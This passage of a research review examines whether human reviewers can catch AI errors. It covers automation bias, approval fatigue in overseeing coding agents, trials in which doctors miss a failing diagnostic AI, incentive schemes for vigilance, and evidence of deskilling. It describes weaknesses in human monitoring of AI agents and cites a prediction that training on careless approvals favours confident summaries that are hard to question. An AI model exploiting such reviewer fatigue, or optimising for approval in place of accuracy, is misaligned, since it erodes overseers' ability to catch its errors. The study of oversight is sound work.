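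In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as many minimum-involvement rules would require. A rule that applies even where the AI is more accurate would mostly cover cases in the last group, where people made things worse. However, the experiments scored people on tasks that researchers chose, and may leave out the outside knowledge that makes a reviewer useful at work.

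*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which left open whether newer AI had solved the problem. The same three researchers returned to the question with generative AI and an almost entirely new set of studies in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, they again found that AI helped people (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, and by a wider margin than before (g = −0.35).

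AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Its agreement with the earlier analysis, which people did by hand, makes extraction errors a less likely explanation for the main result. Both analyses found large differences between experiments, so an average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. They also measured performance only during experiments, so they cannot show how years of working with AI affect a reviewer.

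Some kinds of collaboration do much better. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points on average when they worked with an AI interactively, and they gained even on problems the AI could not solve alone. But in a second dataset, where people only received the AI's advice, the combination gained nothing on the problems the AI got wrong. Reviewing a finished decision is more like receiving advice than working through the problem together.

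Feedback may matter too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that most experiments never gave participants feedback on outcomes, but those that did tended to have better results. AI explanations were associated with gains when participants also got feedback, and with losses when they did not. These comparisons are between different experiments, so other differences could explain the pattern. Plausibly, though, people need to see some outcomes before they can tell a good explanation from a merely persuasive one. A bank's reviewers may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and they never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

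### Why rare errors are harder to catch

The break-even table keeps the hit rate at 60 percent as errors become rarer. Human-factors research, most of it decades old, suggests that it would fall. One reason, which Bainbridge described, is that people cannot stay vigilant for long when very little happens.

Psychologists have also found a low-prevalence effect in visual search. People checking luggage scans for weapons miss a larger share of them when weapons are rare. Later experiments found that much of the effect comes from people becoming more reluctant to report a target, while their ability to tell targets from harmless objects changes less. Some reluctance is sensible, because meeting the break-even condition also requires fewer false alarms as errors become rarer. But reluctance is dangerous when a miss is far worse than a false alarm, as with a weapon on an aircraft.

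Complacency is a further problem. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people carry out several simulated flight tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants missed more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. People monitored the system well when they had nothing else to do, but organisations usually adopt automation so that people can do other work.

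Later research extended the finding from missed alarms to bad advice. According to Qi and Wang's *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias led people using imperfect decision aids to make errors of both omission and commission.

### Approving an agent's requests

The best recent evidence on rare errors comes from coding agents, which ask the user for permission before running certain commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not show that users are careless. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes, so they are clearly willing to object when they have something substantial to judge.

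Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study of what users miss. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests, which looks like a decline in vigilance.

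Anthropic published these results to support replacing manual approval with its own automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose company's database was at stake. Even so, a clearly dangerous command should be easier to recognise than a subtle fault in a long program.

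*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains why overseeing an agent is difficult. Users have to approve actions, check results and anticipate side effects while doing their own work. The agent produces plans, reasoning and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. Users cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

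Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could make the AI worse. Developers often train models on human feedback and treat approval as a sign of success. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are harder to question. This is a reasonable prediction, but it comes from a position paper that does not measure the effect in practice.

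One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while the work is under way. The difference is real, but people do seem to adapt in some ways. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often, moving from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". Usage data cannot establish whether they interrupt at the right moments.

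Smaller studies suggest that users often don't know when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left silent defects. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. Reviewers' confidence may therefore be a poor measure of whether their review is working.

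Better displays have not solved the problem of missed errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate. The added confidence could make matters worse if it leads a company to review less.

Most of this research took place in artificial conditions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that studies of oversight mostly use contrived checking tasks and indirect measures, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI at work. The exact percentages are therefore unlikely to hold at a particular company. The decline over a session is better supported, because older research found the same decline with quite different equipment.

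### Accepting wrong medical advice

The testers had to notice a dangerous command among many safe ones. In medicine, the AI often advises on a case that the doctor could judge alone, so researchers can measure how much doctors' accuracy falls when the advice is wrong.

Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, though the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, reports how often the radiologists rated the mammograms correctly:

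| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of these cases wrong. Thirty percent of the later suggestions were wrong, so the rarity of errors cannot explain the result. The result is an example of automation bias, and it suggests that choosing skilled reviewers reduces the problem but does not remove it.

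*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether doctors would notice an AI system breaking down. In the trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November, 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers called them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Everyone learned at the start that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation.

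The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The AI's advice was right for 90 percent of the recordings in the first block, 60 percent in the second, 50 percent in the third and none in the last. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong. Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last.

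In the first block, participants did worse than the AI alone. The AI made only one error in ten, so whether or not participants caught it, they must have overruled about 10 to 21 percent of the AI's correct advice. That is too many to meet the break-even condition at a 10 percent error rate. In the last block, all of the AI's advice was wrong, so participants' 58 percent accuracy was also their hit rate, close to the 60 percent in the worked example.

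Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight. People and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people without it. In the first block, the participants did not do better than the AI alone. In the later blocks, they did better than the failing AI but worse than people judging the sounds unaided, so a hospital relying on doctors to catch the AI's errors would have done better under those conditions without the AI.

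Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Participants' trust in the AI fell slowly, while their confidence in their own judgement fell faster, even though their unaided accuracy had not declined. The researchers tentatively suggest that the claim of 96 percent accuracy led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

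The trial also tested cognitive forcing, a popular remedy that makes people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues propose it because it should stop people from anchoring on the machine's suggestion. Half of the participants answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. In the last block they were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's advice first. The AI was always wrong in that block, so whenever they changed an answer to agree with it, they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

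The trial had only 24 people in each group, and individual scores varied widely, which is too little evidence to conclude that cognitive forcing makes oversight worse. But the trial does not support the idea that writing down an opinion first is enough to protect it. The conditions were also unlike those in a clinic. Half of the recordings were abnormal, the AI's performance collapsed within 40 cases, and participants could not examine a patient or consult a medical history, which removed much of the independent information that might make a doctor a good check on the AI.

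### When better AI reduces effort

A reviewer may also miss errors because looking for them is not worth the effort. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who can either follow an AI's recommendation or make the effort to reach the right decision. If a right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and the effort subtracts 0.1, they check only when the AI has more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong. The recruiter therefore checks an AI with a 15 percent chance of error and gets the decision right, but follows a better AI with a 5 percent chance of error, which lowers their joint accuracy from 100 percent to 95 percent.

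Careful checking is rarely perfect, so the loss is smaller than the model predicts. Dell'Acqua also ran a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job. They assessed the candidates' mathematical ability, and Dell'Acqua could score their decisions because the applications used data from an international survey that included test results. Each recruiter was given a perfect AI, a high-performing one, a lower-performing one or none, and knew which. Those with the high-performing AI spent less time on each application and were less accurate than those with the lower-performing AI. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

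Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, gives a less dramatic reading of the same results:

| AI assistance | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Lower-performing | 75% | 75.4% |
| High-performing | 85% | 74.4% |

On these figures, the recruiters with the better AI were only one percentage point less accurate than those with the worse one. The better AI alone would have been more than ten points more accurate than the recruiters who used it, so a firm that cared only about accuracy would have done best to keep the AI and remove the recruiters. They overruled it too often, rather than following it too readily. Collins also doubts that the difference between the two groups would replicate, because the two treatments were so similar and the result only just reached statistical significance. Even if it did, the cause would be unclear,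 since the descriptions of the AIs differed in several words as well as in the stated accuracy. The finding that people put in less effort with a better AI seems more secure than the finding that their decisions got worse.

In Qi and Wang's model, reduced effort is not necessarily a problem. Workers who judge the AI's ability correctly can spend less time on each project and complete more of them, so total output rises as the AI improves. Output can fall if workers overestimate the AI and reduce their effort too much. This makes the accuracy figures a company gives its reviewers important, since participants in the heart-sound trial relied on a figure that was no longer true.

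### The cost of paying for vigilance

Employers could try to restore effort by paying for accurate decisions, but Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that this becomes more expensive as AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose that checking a decision costs a worker $1 in effort and catches an error 60 percent of the time, and that the company pays a bonus of R for every decision that turns out to be right. The worker gets the bonus without checking whenever the AI is right, so checking helps only when the AI is wrong and the worker notices. If the AI's error rate is e, checking adds 0.6 × e × R to their expected pay, and is worthwhile to the worker only if that is more than $1. The bonus therefore has to exceed about $167 per decision at a 1 percent error rate and about $1,667 at 0.1 percent. The company would pay it on nearly every decision,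 because nearly all of them are right without checking.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the problem is general. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to one over the AI's error rate. Random spot checks don't avoid this, because a lazy worker's decisions will usually pass them. More complicated pay formulas might slow the growth, but for a risk-neutral worker, the minimum payment under any such formula rises with the logarithm of one over the error rate. Cutting the error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would multiply that minimum by 1.5 instead of ten, but it would still grow without limit as the error rate approached zero.

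These proofs assume that workers care only about money and effort, and that their pay can never fall below zero. A doctor who cares about patients, or fears losing their licence, has reasons to check the AI's work that the proofs leave out. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, warns that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails. It says companies may respond by delaying the adoption of better AI, letting the AI work alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

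Yin and colleagues propose that, instead of paying for ordinary accuracy, the company deliberately make the AI's answer wrong in a small, random share of tasks, called sentinel tasks, and pay a bonus to workers who correct them. Suppose 5 percent of tasks are sentinels. Checking then adds 0.05 × 0.6 times the bonus to the worker's expected pay, so a bonus of just over $33 makes checking worthwhile. The company pays the bonus on about 3 percent of tasks, for an average cost of about $1 per task. This cost does not depend on the AI's own error rate, so it stays the same as the AI improves.

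The method works only if workers cannot recognise a sentinel without doing the check. Yin and colleagues suggest using the AI's real past mistakes because they look natural. They tested the scheme on survey and protein data, where it reduced the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80 and 70 percent respectively. The tests used simulated workers and assumed a relationship between effort and accuracy, so the results do not show how real people would respond. Seeding errors also creates practical difficulties when the decisions affect real people.

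### Directing people to the likely errors

According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary, oversight is also cheaper when people can tell where an AI is likely to fail. If 80 of the 100 errors in the earlier example of 10,000 decisions fall in a recognisable group of 500 cases, such as loan applications from freelancers, the error rate in that group is 16 percent and e/(1 − e) is about 0.19. The reviewer with a 60 percent hit rate and a 5 percent false-alarm rate then easily meets the break-even condition. Reviewing only those 500 cases corrects 48 errors and overturns 21 correct decisions. This reduces the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 73, whereas reviewing all 10,000 raised it to 535.

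*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found in experiments that people put in less effort when the AI was confident and gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own judgement. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the work, although they treat this as something to test in further experiments, not as proof of cause.

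A minimum-involvement rule meant to catch errors would therefore work better if it specified which cases people examine than if it required a signature on all of them. This still leaves 20 errors in the 9,500 cases that nobody reads, and there could be many more if the AI broke down without becoming less confident. In a malfunction like the one in the heart-sound trial, doctors might never receive a doubtful case to check. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers watch for such failures with tools that track results across many patients, where a sudden change in the share of abnormal findings is easier to see than in a single consultation.

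## Whether people lose skill when machines do the work

Participants' unaided accuracy did not decline in the heart-sound trial, but 40 recordings were too few to reveal a gradual loss of skill. The long-run claim is about whether people can still do the task without AI after working with it for months or years.

### What would show a loss of skill

To show that AI has eroded a skill, researchers have to test the same people before and after they start using AI, without letting them use it in either test. They also need a comparison group that kept working without AI, since performance can change with workload, staffing and the mix of cases. The time between the tests has to be long enough for a skill to fade.

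Suppose translators' unaided accuracy falls from 90 to 84 percent in the year after their agency adopts AI, while at a similar agency without AI it falls from 90 to 88 percent. The estimated effect of AI is the difference between the two falls, or 4 percentage points. Without the second agency for comparison, researchers would have attributed the full 6-point fall to AI.

A lower score could also reflect less effort. Someone used to AI may look less carefully on a day without it. That habit might disappear within a week, whereas lost knowledge would take retraining to restore. Researchers can help distinguish the two by retesting people some time after the AI is gone. None of the studies of colonoscopy or flying described below meets every part of this standard.

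### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most widely cited evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop colorectal cancer later. AI detection tools mark suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure.

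Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published the study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, and Zhou (2025) describes its design in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021, and from then on the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors (16 gastroenterologists and three surgeons) had an average of 28 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

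Before the tool was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

Other results were less clear. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed, but they were so rare that the study could have missed a fairly large fall. The doctors found six cancers before and eight after.

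The study measured doctors' unaided performance on real patients before and after exposure to AI, using an outcome that matters to patients. But it had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool, and the exposure was short. If the later colonoscopies were spread evenly over the three months, the average one took place about six weeks after the AI was introduced. In an interview in The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk nevertheless described a drop "after long-term AI use".

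### Rival explanations

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, raised doubts in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. New technology also tends to change a clinic's routine in other ways. Osmani questioned whether doctors with almost three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they may have changed their habits instead. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible causes.

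Zhou notes that the study did not report withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. This figure would help to test the workload explanation, because it should have fallen if doctors were rushing. But a fall would not show that workload was the cause, since doctors might also hurry because they had come to rely on the AI.

Differences between the patients might also explain the lower detection rate, although the most obvious one should have raised it. Women made up 62 percent of patients before the AI arrived and 55 percent after, and men are more likely to have adenomas. The odds of finding an adenoma after the AI arrived were 0.73 times the earlier odds in the raw figures and 0.69 times after the researchers adjusted for patient differences, so the adjustment made the apparent effect slightly larger. Zhou still suspects that unmeasured differences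 remain, partly because it is unclear from the article whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to an examination without AI.

The reason for the colonoscopy could in principle also have a large effect on detection. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, reports that the original article omitted this variable and the journal issued a corrigendum restoring it. In a later Norwegian trial, doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 56 percent of patients under surveillance, mostly for earlier polyps, compared with 30 percent of those with symptoms. For detection to fall by six points at those rates, about 23 percent of all patients would have to be examined for symptoms instead of surveillance. Zhou describes the reasons for colonoscopy as similar overall in the two Polish groups, so a change in those reasons is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

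Bauer also reports that letters to the journal contested the causal interpretation of the study. In one letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the fall but dispute what it means. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and focus on something else. Doctors might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities needed when the AI is absent or misleading.

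Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried in another letter. They cited an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image with AI assistance, which suggests that they were waiting for the AI's marks instead of searching. Someone who brought this habit to an examination without AI would miss adenomas even if they could still recognise one as well as before.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that the field needed rigorous trials to establish whether the effect was real. They also raised the possibility that earlier trials had overstated the benefit of AI. Zhou cites a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials in which detection was 44.7 percent with AI and 36.7 percent without. If the doctors in those trials also used AI on other patients, and this made them worse without it, part of the 8-point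 difference would come from their lost skill. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

### Later colonoscopy studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger trial in Norway that looked for the same effect. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. These polyps are easier to record than adenomas because they need no laboratory analysis.

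| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Their unadjusted detection rate was also higher after they stopped using AI than before they started, but patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for such patient differences. The experienced doctors' rate did not change significantly in any phase. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that exposure to AI had neither improved nor reduced unaided skill.

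The trial is good evidence against a large, lasting loss, but it cannot rule out a smaller one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio (after AI versus before) runs from 0.76 to 1.12, which is consistent with a change from the starting rate of 28.3 percent to anywhere between about 23 and 31 percent. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial also had no comparison group, so if the less experienced doctors improved through ordinary practice over up to two years, that could have hidden a loss.

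Individual doctors' results are weak evidence of whether they lost skill. Six of the 13 had a lower detection rate at the end than at the start, but a doctor with a true rate of 30 percent and 100 colonoscopies in each phase would typically see a difference of six or seven points by chance.

The experienced doctors may also have had little to lose because they did not rely on the AI. It did not raise their detection rate, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. A doctor who ignores the AI's marks still practises the search, so this result does not show what happens to doctors who depend on them.

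Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile their trial with the Polish study. The Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The experienced Norwegian doctors did their final colonoscopies, on average, about four months after those with AI. The fall in the Polish doctors' performance may therefore have been temporary. Even a temporary fall would matter to a hospital whose AI fails without warning, because its doctors, like the Polish ones, would have no time to recover.

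*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a study of one Japanese hospital from 2021 to 2023, does not fit this explanation. Half of the endoscopy rooms had AI, and the same doctors worked both with and without it, much as in Poland. The researchers tracked detection with a running total that rose when doctors beat a target rate and fell when they missed it. Unaided detection did not decline over the three years. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of colonoscopies before the AI arrived seemed to improve even when working without it, while the others did not change significantly.

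*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, called this result reassuring, but noted that the study took place at one centre, included no beginners and had developers of the AI on its research team. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may have improved over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. Every doctor used the AI, so the study cannot show how much they would have improved without it.

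The detection rate may also miss the most important part of the skill. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that the Japanese doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They suggested that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answered that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, too large for the AI to make much difference. They thought unmeasured differences between the patients were a more likely cause. That is plausible, but if the matched groups differed this much in ways nobody measured, unmeasured changes in the patients over the three years could also have hidden a loss of skill.

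The evidence on beginners is even more limited. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors in total, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the difference.

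These studies make a large, permanent loss of skill among experienced doctors unlikely over the periods they covered. Doctors may still lose some skill temporarily while they are using AI; one study is evidence for this and one is evidence against it. No study has randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for several years and then tested both groups unaided.

### Airline pilots

Pilots have worked with capable automation for much longer than doctors have. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviews three studies that tested pilots in simulators.

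Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan their instruments fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

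This pattern fits broader research on memory and practice. Gan and Gan cite a 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues, which found that unused skills fade faster for cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than for physical ones. This finding is a concern for human oversight of AI because checking a loan decision or a block of code is almost entirely cognitive. Bainbridge had expected both cognitive and physical skills to deteriorate.

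The other two studies were about recent practice. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that airline pilots' manual handling was related to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual precision approach, in which the pilot flies by hand along a set path to the runway. Recent flight practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

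In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cited Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that excessive automation had reduced pilots' manual skills. The study supports this only indirectly, because it compared different pilots at one time and did not follow the same pilots over time. Pilots who are good at flying by hand may choose to do it more often. Casner and colleagues had no record of how well their pilots navigated before relying on automation, so some may never have been good at navigating.

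Even so, the results help in deciding what kind of involvement a rule should require. The pilot studies suggest that regular practice does more to maintain skill than a long career, and that an organisation could not rely on its veterans for years after automating their work.

### Skills that never form

A trainee who uses AI from the start may never acquire the skill, and comparing the trainee's performance before and after would not reveal this. Suppose a trainee's unaided accuracy rises from 20 to 45 percent during a year of training with AI. The trainee has lost nothing, but might have reached 60 percent by practising without AI. To measure this 15-point shortfall, researchers need to compare the trainee with similar trainees who did not use AI.

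It is easier to compare students who learn with and without AI than to study experts over a long period, so the evidence on learners is better. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reviews several randomised experiments. In one, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some high-school students access to AI while they practised mathematics, then tested everyone without it. Students with a standard ChatGPT interface got practice grades 48 percent higher than those of students without AI, but their exam grades were 17 percent lower. Students with an AI tutor that gave hints instead of answers also did better in practice, and their exam grades were not lower.

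Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect in adults. They asked 52 software developers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Developers who used AI then averaged 50 percent on a quiz about the library, compared with 67 percent for those who worked without AI. Those who used AI were not significantly faster at the tasks on average.

How much the developers learned seemed to depend heavily on how they used the AI. Those who asked it for explanations still learned the library, while those who had it write or debug the code scored far lower. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned access to the AI, but the developers chose how to use it. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or capable to begin with, so telling everyone to ask for them might not produce the same scores. The mathematics experiment gives stronger evidence on this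 point because the researchers decided which students got hints and which got answers.

Both experiments tested learning over a short period. Autor and colleagues (2026) ran a longer trial with practising patent lawyers, in conditions closer to ordinary work. Some of the lawyers had AI for three months, and it improved the drafting they did with it. The lawyers then did a task without AI. Senior lawyers who had used AI did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than those who had not, but their scores were more spread out, with more good results and more poor ones. Autor and colleagues interpret this as AI speeding up learning for some juniors and replacing it for others.

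The lawyers' trial comes closer to the standard for measuring skill loss than the other studies of professionals in this section. It had a comparison group and tested the lawyers unaided. It didn't test them beforehand, but random assignment makes up for much of that. The trial found no skill loss among senior lawyers, at least over three months.

### Competitive programmers

Yao's own study covers a longer period, from 2018 to 2025. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. Some of them also took part in the International Collegiate Programming Contest or the International Olympiad in Informatics, which ban AI and supervise contestants in person.

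The data do not show who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of it in how people practised. Someone who gets code from an AI assistant should solve more problems on the first attempt, make fewer attempts per problem and spend less time on quick rounds of debugging. Yao combined these signs into a single measure, and practice shifted towards this pattern among people who joined the site in later years. The timing of the shift did not closely match the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, which is one reason to be careful about attributing it to AI.

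Among users who never appeared at the two supervised contests, those whose practice looked more AI-assisted improved slightly more slowly after ChatGPT's release. Users whose practice looked one standard deviation more AI-assisted gained about 18 fewer rating points, a difference of roughly 6 percent of the average gain. Among users who appeared at the contests, the association was smaller and not statistically significant.

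At the collegiate contest, the relationship was reversed. Among contestants who had started on Codeforces in the AI era, teams scored higher if their members had previously shifted further towards the AI-like pattern, although the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). Yao suggests that programmers can use AI either to replace their practice or to support it. Qualifying rounds without AI would then filter out most of those who used it as a replacement, leaving mainly those it helped.

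A simpler explanation for part of this is that programmers who are getting better also solve more problems on the first attempt and need less debugging, so Yao's measure may partly pick up skill. Greater skill could raise contest scores without any help from AI. Yao compared these contestants with those who had joined before the AI era and found a stronger relationship in the later group, which counts against this explanation but does not rule it out. The study is most useful as a warning about records of AI-assisted work, because two programmers can have equally impressive practice histories when only one of them could do the work alone.

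### People who improved

Some people have become better at a task after machines surpassed them at it. Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman Go program to assess more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before, and these tended to be better than the new moves of earlier years.

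Yao, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. Lower-rated players gained most, while the ratings of players at world-champion level did not change.

These results show that contact with a superior machine does not necessarily erode skill. But Go and chess players study with the machine rather than delegating their games to it, and they must then compete without it, so they have good reason to understand a strong move and not just copy it. Yao makes this point about chess, where the computer replaces the opponent and the player still does the thinking. If an office lets AI draft every contract, its staff neither practise drafting nor later have to do it without AI.

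Customer service is closer to ordinary work, because people use AI during the task itself. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied a call centre that gave its agents an AI assistant to help them answer customers. When the assistant was down, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. They had apparently learned from its suggestions. While it was running, novices and less skilled agents gained the most.

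The call-centre result is a serious counterexample to the general claim because it is direct evidence of how agents perform at work without the assistant. But it measures speed, and a fast agent may not be good at noticing when the assistant suggests something false. While using the assistant, the agents also still read its suggestions, replied to customers and could see how customers reacted, which gave them a chance to learn. Under full automation, they would have had no chats to learn from.

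### When losing a skill does no harm

Even a real loss of skill may be worth accepting. Few people would object to an accountant who has become slow at long division, because calculators are always at hand and almost never wrong. Van de Sande and colleagues make the same comparison when they argue that hospitals should manage changes in skill rather than retreat from AI.

The harm from losing a skill depends partly on how often people have to work without the machine. Suppose AI raises a clinic's adenoma detection from 28 to 34 percent, while its doctors' unaided detection falls to 22 percent, as in Poland. If the AI is unavailable for 1 percent of colonoscopies, overall detection is 33.9 percent, still well above the original 28. The few patients examined without the AI would be worse off than before the clinic adopted it. Overall detection would fall below 28 percent only if the AI were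 unavailable for more than half of colonoscopies.

If AI does not improve detection in a clinic, there is no gain to offset any loss of unaided skill. Experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found no more polyps with AI than without it. Zhou reports that a three-month trial of the same product at Stanford also found no significant benefit, with detection at 40.1 percent with AI and 41.8 percent without.

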